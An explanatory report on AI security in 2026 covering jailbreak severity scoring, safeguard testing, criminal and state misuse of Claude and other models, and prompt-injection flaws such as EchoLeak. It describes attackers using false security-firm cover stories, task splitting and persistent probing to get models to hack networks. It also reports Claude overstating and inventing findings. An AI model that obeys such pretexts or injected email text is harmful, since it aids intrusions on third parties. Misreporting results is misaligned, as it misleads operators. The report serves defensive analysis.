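The evidence supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous the reported output was. Anthropic made the comparison with other models itself, but Moussouris reached a similar view from the report, and the officials quoted by Axios do not dispute the comparison. The claim that the safety systems had no flaw is harder to accept. The technique counts as a jailbreak, though a minor one, because by Anthropic's later account it got an answer that the safeguards should have blocked as a precaution.

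The government's concern was better justified than its remedy. Export controls restrict users by nationality, but an American criminal could have used the technique as easily as a foreign one. The order stopped the jailbreak only because Anthropic shut down the service, since it could not tell which users were foreign.

On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

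The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which makes the model less useful for some of the defensive work that Moussouris wanted to protect. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive when it first came out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

### A scale for the severity of a jailbreak

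Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious Amazon's finding was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It had been developing the scale with the companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations early access to powerful models for defensive work. The idea was based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10.

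Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes. The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could become a practical problem.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
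| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it confidential | The technique is already public |

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below it.

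If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding rates CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Without this rule, a famous trick that got a model to recite a textbook example would collect points for being easy and well known. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes such a case from the draft's appendix, a harmless database attack like those in common tutorials, which rates CJS-0. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4.

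Under the other rule, reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak has no quick fix, because it becomes worse in combination with another open finding, or because a single output is dangerous enough to justify a higher level. This makes it harder for a vendor to lower its own score, although the vendor can still dispute the four scores that make up the sum.

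### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic explains capability gain using Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a widely used logging component. The vulnerability became public in December 2021. The appendix describes three hypothetical cases in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw.

Two of the cases are set in December 2021, on the assumption that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell at the time. The attacker gains something unavailable elsewhere, so the jailbreak is more severe. In the third case, someone does the same thing with a present-day model, but every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell. Capability gain therefore scores 0, the scoring stops there, and the level is CJS-0.

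The example also shows why reviewers need to be able to raise a level. If the technique used in 2021 could find only Log4Shell, it would score 0 for breadth, which would lower the sum even though the discovery could endanger computers all over the world. Reviewers could then raise the level, because the listed reasons for doing so include a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software.

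One objection is that a vendor's score then depends on what its rivals' models can do. If a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the same jailbreak of Fable 5 is scored as less severe, even though the world has become more dangerous. Five companies might also each release a model that gives the same dangerous help, and each could point to the others and say that its own jailbreak added nothing.

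Still, the comparison is useful for deciding what to fix first. An attacker will generally use the cheapest source of help, so blocking one source does little good while an equally useful one remains open. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, while it jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. If an attacker can get the same help from Gemini for under $300, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that costs far more adds little to the danger.

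The scale is much less suitable for judging whether a vendor's safeguards work. A bypass that produces something harmless still reveals a gap in the classifier, but under the zero rule that gap doesn't count towards the score. Anthropic and the government disagreed about roughly this issue in June. Under the draft, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero for capability gain, because so many other models could produce the same results. That supports Anthropic's view of the output but doesn't address the officials' worry about the next bypass. A report on a jailbreak should therefore give the severity of the output and the reliability of the bypass separately, and include a date because the baseline for severity keeps changing.

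Resilient Cyber raises two other objections. The first is that the scale ignores where a model is deployed, although jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is much less serious than jailbreaking an agent that can change a company's live systems. CVSS has a similar weakness, and the US government no longer uses it to set deadlines for federal agencies to fix vulnerabilities, but uses a method that accounts for context instead. The second objection is that AI companies would own the scale by which others judge them. Resilient Cyber would prefer an established outside body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

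In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The proposal has wider backing than one company's draft, but it still comes from the industry whose models it would grade.

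### How well current safeguards hold up

No vendor can promise a jailbreak-proof model. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how long it takes to find or how much harm it allows, so testers measure the effort needed to find one.

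The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, compared with minutes for the previous generation of models. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this is a roughly 40-fold improvement, but every system tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

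AISI's 2026 results show that the best safeguards could still be broken. In February, the institute announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's testers had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Those six hours were the time a skilled team took to discover a technique. Someone who obtains the finished technique may need only seconds to use it, which is why the CJS scale scores discoverability separately.

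Protection also varies greatly by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological misuse requests but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. He attributed improved safeguards to companies' effort and investment, for example in separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. A headline about a ten-minute jailbreak may therefore concern a subject the vendor has not tried very hard to protect.

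Other testers use different measures, so their results are not directly comparable. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran four families of automated attack on Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Its *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that both models resisted most attacks. Disguising requests in fixed ways almost never worked, and attacks that adapted to the model's replies produced most of the successes. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1 and counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five AI judges agreed, instead of two of three.

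The testing company Gray Swan estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 1.4% for requests about chemical weapons to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. An attacker can try many times. If every attempt were independent, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time at 1.4% and about 95% of the time at 5.7%. Real attempts are not independent, and a vendor that notices dozens of blocked requests can close the account. A low success rate per attempt therefore protects much better when someone is watching for repeated failures.

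### Repairing a jailbreak

A vendor can retrain a model or adjust a classifier on its own servers without customers having to install anything. If a model's weights are downloadable, the vendor can improve the next release but cannot change the copies people already have. After adjusting a classifier, the vendor should test it on variants of the jailbreak technique and on ordinary requests, because a classifier that reliably blocks one reported prompt may still miss new variants or start blocking harmless requests.

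Better checks on users could ease the trade-off. If Anthropic could reliably tell a professional penetration tester from a criminal, it could relax the classifiers for all verified defenders, as it already does for selected partners, and keep them strict for everyone else.

Vendors also need outsiders to report jailbreaks before criminals use them, and many pay for these reports through bug bounties. Anthropic has a standing bounty for universal jailbreaks. When Fable 5 returned, the company opened a separate programme for potential cyber jailbreaks of that model and set up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures for the most severe findings as soon as it confirms their severity.

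Gleave and co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Even FAR.AI, which Gleave leads and which tests models for many developers before release, finds that companies dispute the severity of the problems it reports, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. An agreed severity scale would help with the disputes, provided that someone other than the vendor can assign the score. Solving the other two problems would require vendors to commit to a deadline for each severity level.

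## Platform misuse: attackers who use an AI product against others

In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking person used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, as well as the software companies that serve them. Anthropic, which labels this attacker GTG-50029, counted 42 targets and found that the attacker had broken into at least 14. The attacks mostly harmed people who may never have used Claude.

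### From an account to a victim

The attacker gained access to Claude by stealing API keys, using a scanning program to find ones that developers had left in public software packages by mistake. The attacker then rotated requests among the working keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own traffic. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and its requests appeared to Anthropic to come from paying customers. The owners were better placed to notice, because they were being charged for requests they had not made.

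Other attackers open accounts in bulk. In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a group linked to China that had tried to use software to register premium AI accounts automatically, complete the phone verification and then cancel the accounts. Another group used a relay that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Pooling spreads one attacker's requests over many accounts, so each account looks less suspicious.

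Some attackers buy access from resellers, who get much of it from thieves. Anthropic found one group that advertised cheap Claude access but passed its customers' requests to a different model. It installed software that stole the customers' real Anthropic credentials, then sold those to other resellers. Thieves also use stolen access themselves. In the account thefts of August 2026, they used up their victims' usage quotas, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026).

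Once attackers have access, they often split the work into small tasks. GTG-50029 had separate agents for surveying targets, reviewing code and checking findings from different AI models. Each request shows a vendor only part of the operation, and the vendor can't see requests sent to a competitor's model. Attackers commonly use models from more than one vendor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different points in an operation, along with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts.

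The model then writes code or runs tools. GTG-50029 had Claude develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used the exploit to create administrator accounts on at least four sites. The vendor may have a detailed record of the break-in if an agent runs the commands, because the results return to the model's context. If the attacker runs the code elsewhere, the vendor has a record of the code but not of what happened when it ran.

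Finally, platform misuse harms someone. The attacker took about 140,000 records, which included users' political opinions, from one platform for managing political campaigns. The attacker also built a dark-web search engine where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted political movement.

Only the victims could establish some of these facts. Anthropic estimates that the attacker took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases, a range wide enough to suggest how uncertain a vendor's view of the damage can be. The victims could check what was taken and whether it was genuine. They also had to find anything the attacker had left behind. In one case this included malicious code in the backups, so restoring the site would have infected it again. But a victim's logs record scans, logins and downloads, which may look much the same whether a person or a model issued the commands, so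 the victim often can't tell that an AI was involved, or which one.

### Why misuse often needs no jailbreak

According to Google, attackers mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does. Administrators and intruders may both ask for a script that lists the machines on a network. Whether its use is legitimate depends on the network owner's consent, which the request can't prove or disprove. One extortionist in Anthropic's September 2026 report even claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted.

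Outside hacking, the requests can look even more innocent. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, that asked ChatGPT for comic strips about electricity prices. Such comics are legitimate in themselves, and the deception took place outside ChatGPT, when they were posted on X from fake American accounts.

When a request looks suspicious, attackers tend to supply a cover story, saying that they work for a security company or that the target has invited them to look for flaws. Google calls this "persona-driven jailbreaking", which is fair if the story produces help that the model would otherwise refuse. It is an unusual jailbreak, though, because the attacker doesn't need strange wording or a disguised request, just a lie that the model can't check and that a human consultant might also believe.

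### Models that run without a vendor

A vendor can notice misuse only when the model runs on its servers. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private computers has no account to ban and leaves the vendor no logs. The attacker can also train away the model's refusals. Investigators then have to rely on the victim's records and the attacker's mistakes.

OpenAI reports that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run locally. Yet the operators in its June 2026 report used ChatGPT, which they had to reach through VPNs because OpenAI does not offer it in China. OpenAI says it can't tell why they chose it. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers is an intermediate case, because it can keep logs and close accounts much as the original developer could.

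### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), counts roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

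The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. A person entered a target, and a framework the group had built divided the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, then assigned them to several copies of Claude. People approved the move from surveying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

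Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of activity, which peaked at thousands of requests, several per second. The report does not specify what this is a percentage of. If it is working time, people would account for only about 3–5% in the two examples, pairing the low figures with each other and the high figures with each other. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes the work of building the framework.

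Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. So the operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic is the only source for this account. Its report names no victims and gives no evidence for the attribution to China. It also contains no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses or malware signatures, that other defenders can search for in their own systems. When the report came out, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised this omission and objected that the techniques described were off-the-shelf ones that defenders could already detect. Neither complaint is a reason to doubt that the campaign happened, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the 80–90%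 figure, which is the company's estimate about its own product.

### The intrusions in Mexico

The evidence in the Mexican case came from Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, rather than from the vendors. Its researchers were looking for traces of active hackers online when they found publicly accessible material that included long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Gambit published its findings on 25 February 2026, the same day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to want attention.

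Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports Gambit's findings. The activity began in December 2025 and lasted about a month. The attacker exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities and took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. The number of records exceeds Mexico's population, so it can't be a count of living people. Gambit's list of victims includes the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. Gambit did not identify the attacker and does not believe a foreign government was involved.

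In the conversations, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty and asked Claude to test the tax authority's defences, but also told it to delete logs. Claude objected that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, and Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic told reporters that the attacker had jailbroken Claude through continuous probing, and that Claude still refused some requests afterwards. The incident is therefore both a jailbreak and a case of platform misuse.

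Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI also banned accounts. Gambit says the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude got stuck, for example to learn how to move through a network and how likely detection was. OpenAI, however, says it identified attempts to break its rules and that its tools refused to comply.

The Mexican authorities mostly disputed the breaches or kept quiet. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's state government denied any breach of its systems and said only federal networks were affected. The tax authority did not comment at first, though SC Media later listed it among the bodies that dismissed the report.

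Dragos, an industrial security company, helped Gambit analyse the intrusion at the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that an AI had written. It confirms a significant compromise of the utility's office network in January 2026. Dragos also found that OpenAI's models had processed collected data and produced structured Spanish text. This is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT refusing every request, but both accounts could be true if it refused openly hostile requests and accepted data-processing requests that looked ordinary.

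During the intrusion, the attacker asked Claude to survey the office network. Claude found a server linking that network to the industrial equipment and, unprompted, identified it as important. It then tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker reached the control systems. This is still misuse because a person deliberately sent Claude into the utility's network, whereas in the later OpenAI case, agents attacked companies that nobody had told them to enter.

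The evidence is strongest for the water utility, where both Gambit and Dragos studied the attacker's tools, although Dragos worked from material that Gambit had recovered. The electoral institute denies Gambit's finding, but an organisation that has "found no breach" may have missed one. Jalisco denied a breach of its own systems but implied that federal ones had been affected. Someone almost certainly used Claude to break into several Mexican public bodies, but estimates of how many, and of how much data was taken, rely largely on Gambit's account.

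### The vendors' threat reports in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Besides GTG-50029, its main hacking cases include these:

| Operators, according to Anthropic | Reach | What the AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Russian spies | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product detected it |
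| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | One breach of a software provider exposed the data of about 200 of its customers | In about 34 hours, agents collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations, doing nearly all the work |
| Chinese-speaking spies, including two undergraduates | Roughly 50 organisations targeted | An unattended process found more than a dozen possible unknown vulnerabilities in a month |

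This report is easier to check than the one from 2025. It includes indicators of compromise, and some details match other companies' findings. For example, the Russian group tampered with hotels' guest Wi-Fi to infect visitors' devices, a method Microsoft had described independently in July. Such matches support the report's account of the attacks more than its account of Claude's part in them, which only Anthropic could observe.

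OpenAI's June 2026 report is about two Chinese influence campaigns, both of which attracted little or no engagement. Its October 2025 report also covered hacking. One case from that report, *Cyber Operation* (2025), describes accounts that tried to use ChatGPT to develop malware, including programs for stealing passwords. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminals because their users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups.

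In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Criminals had planned to use it on many targets at once, and Google thinks its warning to the maker may have prevented this. The evidence for AI is the code's textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and invented severity score. Google does not believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini.

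By November, Google was describing a general shift. In the subtitle of the autumn edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it says that "agentic threat activity" has crossed "a significant threshold". The accompanying announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), also promotes a defensive product built on Gemini.

### Enabling attacks or speeding them up

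Researchers call the extra capability an attacker gets from AI "uplift". Anthropic judges it by speed, scale and depth, and asks how much more harm an attacker caused than they would have without AI.

Much of the evidence suggests that attackers are using AI to carry out known attacks faster. CyberScoop reached that conclusion from OpenAI's October 2025 report, in which criminals and government agencies added AI to their existing methods. Dragos found no new techniques in the attack on the Mexican water utility, where Claude wrote a 17,000-line attack program whose 49 modules all built on publicly available methods. Even Anthropic, which makes some of the largest claims about what attackers can now do, says that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises.

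There are partial exceptions. The WordPress flaw that GTG-50029 exploited and the vulnerability in Google's case were both new, although the WordPress flaw was of a known type. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) also reports malware that uses AI to change its own behaviour while running, but Google's later report still calls many such tools experimental.

A technique can be well known and still be beyond a particular attacker's skills. The person who broke into the water utility showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, according to Dragos, and Claude supplied that knowledge. GTG-50029, working alone, wrote exploits, ran intrusions into 14 organisations and built a search engine. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Google had reached a similar view by September. AI mostly saves time for a state agency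 with skilled staff, but a lone amateur may be unable to carry out an attack without it.

AI can also speed up attacks, which leaves defenders less time to notice an intruder. At the water utility, Claude turned a basic program for controlling infected machines into a professional one within two days, and Dragos thinks AI cut the time needed to build such tools from days or weeks to hours. An attack that wasn't worth a week of a skilled person's time may also become worthwhile if an agent can do it in an afternoon, so small organisations that were once too unprofitable to attack may become reasonable targets.

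None of this measures uplift directly, because nobody can observe what GTG-50029 would have done without Claude. Anthropic's statement that such campaigns used to need teams is the judgement of experienced investigators rather than an experimental result. The failures are also informative. At the water utility, Claude recognised the most valuable server but couldn't get in because its list of likely passwords did not contain the right one.

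### What vendors' reports cannot show

A vendor can report only the misuse that it has caught or that somebody has pointed out to it, so the attackers in these reports may be unusually careless. The Mexican attacker left conversations where strangers could find them, and one ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of their own server. A more careful criminal could have done the same without appearing in any report. Anthropic said it investigated Gambit's claims, which suggests that its own monitoring had not fully uncovered a campaign that ran for weeks.

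The reports don't give rates either. Anthropic says it chose its September cases because they were notable, not because they were typical. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but that total covers breaches of any of the company's policies, including use from unsupported countries. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of those accounts had used AI to write malware or similar tools. The share among all criminal hackers may be lower, because writing malware may be easier to detect than, say, asking for help with a database.

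Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the period, but that absence is equally hard to interpret. Its safeguards may have deterred attackers, as the company suggests. But attackers also had little time to use Fable 5, which had been on sale for less than three months by the end of August and was offline for nearly three weeks of that.

Google has an advantage because it owns Mandiant, a firm that victims hire after a break-in. This lets it see some attacks from the victim's side, including ones that used other companies' models, but only those on Mandiant's clients and whatever else its researchers come across. All these companies also have something to sell, and a frightening report can advertise a model's ability, a security product or, in Gambit's case, a new company.

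### Responding to misuse

Misuse doesn't require a defect in the AI product, so a software patch to the product may not prevent it. The patches that would have helped against the espionage campaign were missing from the victims' systems. Claude Code ran commands for the spies just as it does for programmers. Removing that ability would take it away from everyone, including Anthropic's investigators, who used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence.

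The vendor's most direct response is to ban the accounts. In the espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts over ten days as it identified them. Bans are less effective when attackers can register new accounts automatically. If the attacker is using a stolen key, a ban also cuts off the innocent owner, so the vendor should cancel the key and tell the owner about the leak. Even that may not be enough, because Anthropic describes malware that stays on a victim's computer and sends the thief each new login session after a reset.

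Vendors also share indicators of compromise with one another and with security firms. Attackers use several models, so a vendor that bans someone without telling its competitors may only push them to another model. In the Mexican case, Gambit's contact with OpenAI led to bans at OpenAI too. Shared malware signatures quickly lose value if attackers have agents that rebuild the malware as soon as a product detects it. Traces of how attackers get access may stay useful for longer. Google suggests that AI companies look for network data associated with services that pool accounts.

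The vendor may be the first to know about an intrusion, so it needs to tell victims and police quickly. In one breach described in Anthropic's September report, the attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A warning the next day would have been too late to stop the takeover, but it could still have helped the company cancel stolen passwords and check its backups before restoring them. *ARTEX and Friends*, published by Google and Mandiant in October 2026, is a guide for organisations recovering from "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use agent frameworks.

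Checking who customers are addresses the lie behind many of these cases, but criminals will try to defeat the checks. One group in Anthropic's report had automated the creation of verified accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces, including the identity checks. A thief with a verified customer's key would also get that customer's privileges. Even when a customer passes the check honestly, it doesn't show whether a target's owner has agreed to an attack. Vendors could ask to see the owner's written permission, which human testers normally obtain, before a model attacks a live system. This would slow legitimate work, though, and wouldn't bind anyone running an open-weight model.

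## Product flaws: defects in shipped AI software

A product flaw endangers customers who are using the software properly. In most misuse cases, the AI product works as designed, but a criminal is using it.

Some product flaws are bugs in the software around a model, and programmers can fix them like any other bug. Attackers exploit others through prompt injection. A vendor can block a particular injection, but nobody has shown how to completely stop models from following injected instructions.

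### Ordinary bugs: opening a project in Claude Code

Programmers often download projects written by strangers. A project can include a settings file for Claude Code so that a whole team uses the same configuration, and anyone who can edit the project can edit that file. When a programmer starts Claude Code in a new project, they see a dialog where they can confirm that they trust the project's contents. The dialog marks a trust boundary, a point where a system must accept or reject something from a less trusted source. Until the programmer agrees, nothing in the project should affect their computer.

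*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the security company Check Point found in this arrangement. In the earliest, the settings file could contain commands that ran automatically when Claude Code started. The dialog mentioned running files "with your permission", but once the programmer accepted it, the commands ran without a further request.

The flaw CVE-2025-59536 could be exploited without the programmer accepting the trust dialog. Claude Code can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for such connections, and opening a connection can run a command on the programmer's computer. A project's settings could approve the project's own connections in advance. In Check Point's test, the command ran before the programmer had answered the trust dialog. An attacker could have used this to take control of the computer.

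CVE-2026-21852 exposed API keys. A project's settings could change where Claude Code sent its requests, and Claude Code sent the first ones before the programmer had answered the dialog asking whether to trust the project. Each request contained the programmer's key, so an attacker could have obtained it by directing the requests to their own server. The attacker could then have run up charges and accessed files in the team's shared workspace.

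ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* gives severity scores of 8.7 to each of the two flaws that let attackers run commands and 5.3 to the one that exposed keys. But the flaw with the lower score may put more people at risk. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that a stolen key might open a whole team's files, while the other two flaws compromised one programmer's computer.

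None of these attacks involved deceiving the model, and Anthropic could repair the software directly. Claude Code now waits for the programmer's answer before it starts any MCP connection or sends any request. Anthropic fixed CVE-2025-59536 in version 1.0.111 and CVE-2026-21852 in version 2.0.65. For the automatic commands, it wrote a clearer warning, so the protection still depends on the programmer reading it. Check Point says that settings files in tools like this one "effectively become part of the execution layer" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026), but programmers tend to regard such files as harmless and review them less carefully than code.

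### Flaws that work through prompt injection

EchoLeak is the name researchers at Aim Labs gave to a 2025 email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers an employee's questions using emails, documents and chats the employee is allowed to see. Anyone can send the employee an email, so Copilot reads text from strangers while it has access to confidential files. Copilot followed instructions in a stranger's email when it should have treated the email only as something to read, so the attacker could obtain data that only the employee should have seen.

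Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, attributes this kind of theft to the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. In EchoLeak, the model put the stolen data into a web address in Copilot's answer, and that address was the way out. A vendor can stop the theft by removing any one of the three, even if the model is still as easy to deceive. For example, the application could refuse to contact unfamiliar addresses.

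Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), customers did not have to do anything.

A similar flaw, CVE-2026-21520, affected Copilot Studio, which Microsoft's customers use to build their own agents. The official record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), describes an attacker who could view sensitive information over a network without logging in. Again, the boundary between an outsider's text and the information available to the agent failed. Pustozerova and colleagues classify both flaws as vulnerabilities in an agent's data, and list others that involve an agent's context or tools.

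An attack can also combine prompt injection with ordinary bugs. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) describes an attack from June 2026 that used prompt injection with two conventional web flaws. It could steal emails, security codes and files after the victim clicked a single link. Fixing a conventional flaw can stop such an attack without any change to the model.

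### From a private report to a public record

Researchers who find a flaw normally report it privately to the vendor, which reproduces the problem and writes a fix. An authorised organisation assigns a CVE identifier; Microsoft does this for its own products. The vendor usually adds a severity score, releases the fix and publishes a notice. The researchers publish the details later, because doing so earlier would help attackers while customers were still exposed.

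| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Public notice | Researchers' account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, automatic commands | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 | 25 February 2026 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 25 February 2026 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 25 February 2026 |
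| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | June 2025 |
| Copilot Studio, CVE-2026-21520 | Found 24 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 22 January 2026 | April 2026 |

The fixes for Claude Code took 19 to 61 days, and the fix for EchoLeak took about four months. These are a few cases that ended well, so they don't show how long vendors usually take. Some laws set deadlines for reporting flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

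The CVE system developed around software that customers install, for which a record can list the affected versions. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers have no version to check. The EchoLeak record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) has a dash in place of a version number and is tagged "exclusively hosted service".

Customers can still use such a record to learn that their data was at risk until the fix, and then search their own logs for that period. But vendors do not always create one. Capsule Security, which found the Copilot Studio flaw, also drew attention to a parallel flaw at Salesforce that had no CVE, according to diyhaven858's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, a repost of a VentureBeat article. CVE counts may therefore understate the number of flaws in hosted AI products, and a vendor with few CVEs may simply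 disclose less.

### Working out EchoLeak's score

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a critical base score of 9.3 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. An assessor using this system chooses a value for each of eight properties, and the system converts most of those values into numerical weights. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, assessed the same flaw and chose different values for two of the properties.

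| Property | Microsoft's value | Weight | NVD's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 | Low |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 | None |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 | None |
| Scope | Changed | Selects the formula | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | 0.22 | None |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 | None |

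Integrity here means protection against unauthorised changes to data. Scope is "changed" if a flaw in one component can harm something under a different security authority.

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out how to combine the weights. The first four measure how easily someone can exploit the flaw:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The last three measure the damage. The formula first combines them into one number, then applies a conversion for flaws whose scope is changed:

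Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

The base score is then:

1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which the standard rounds up to 9.3

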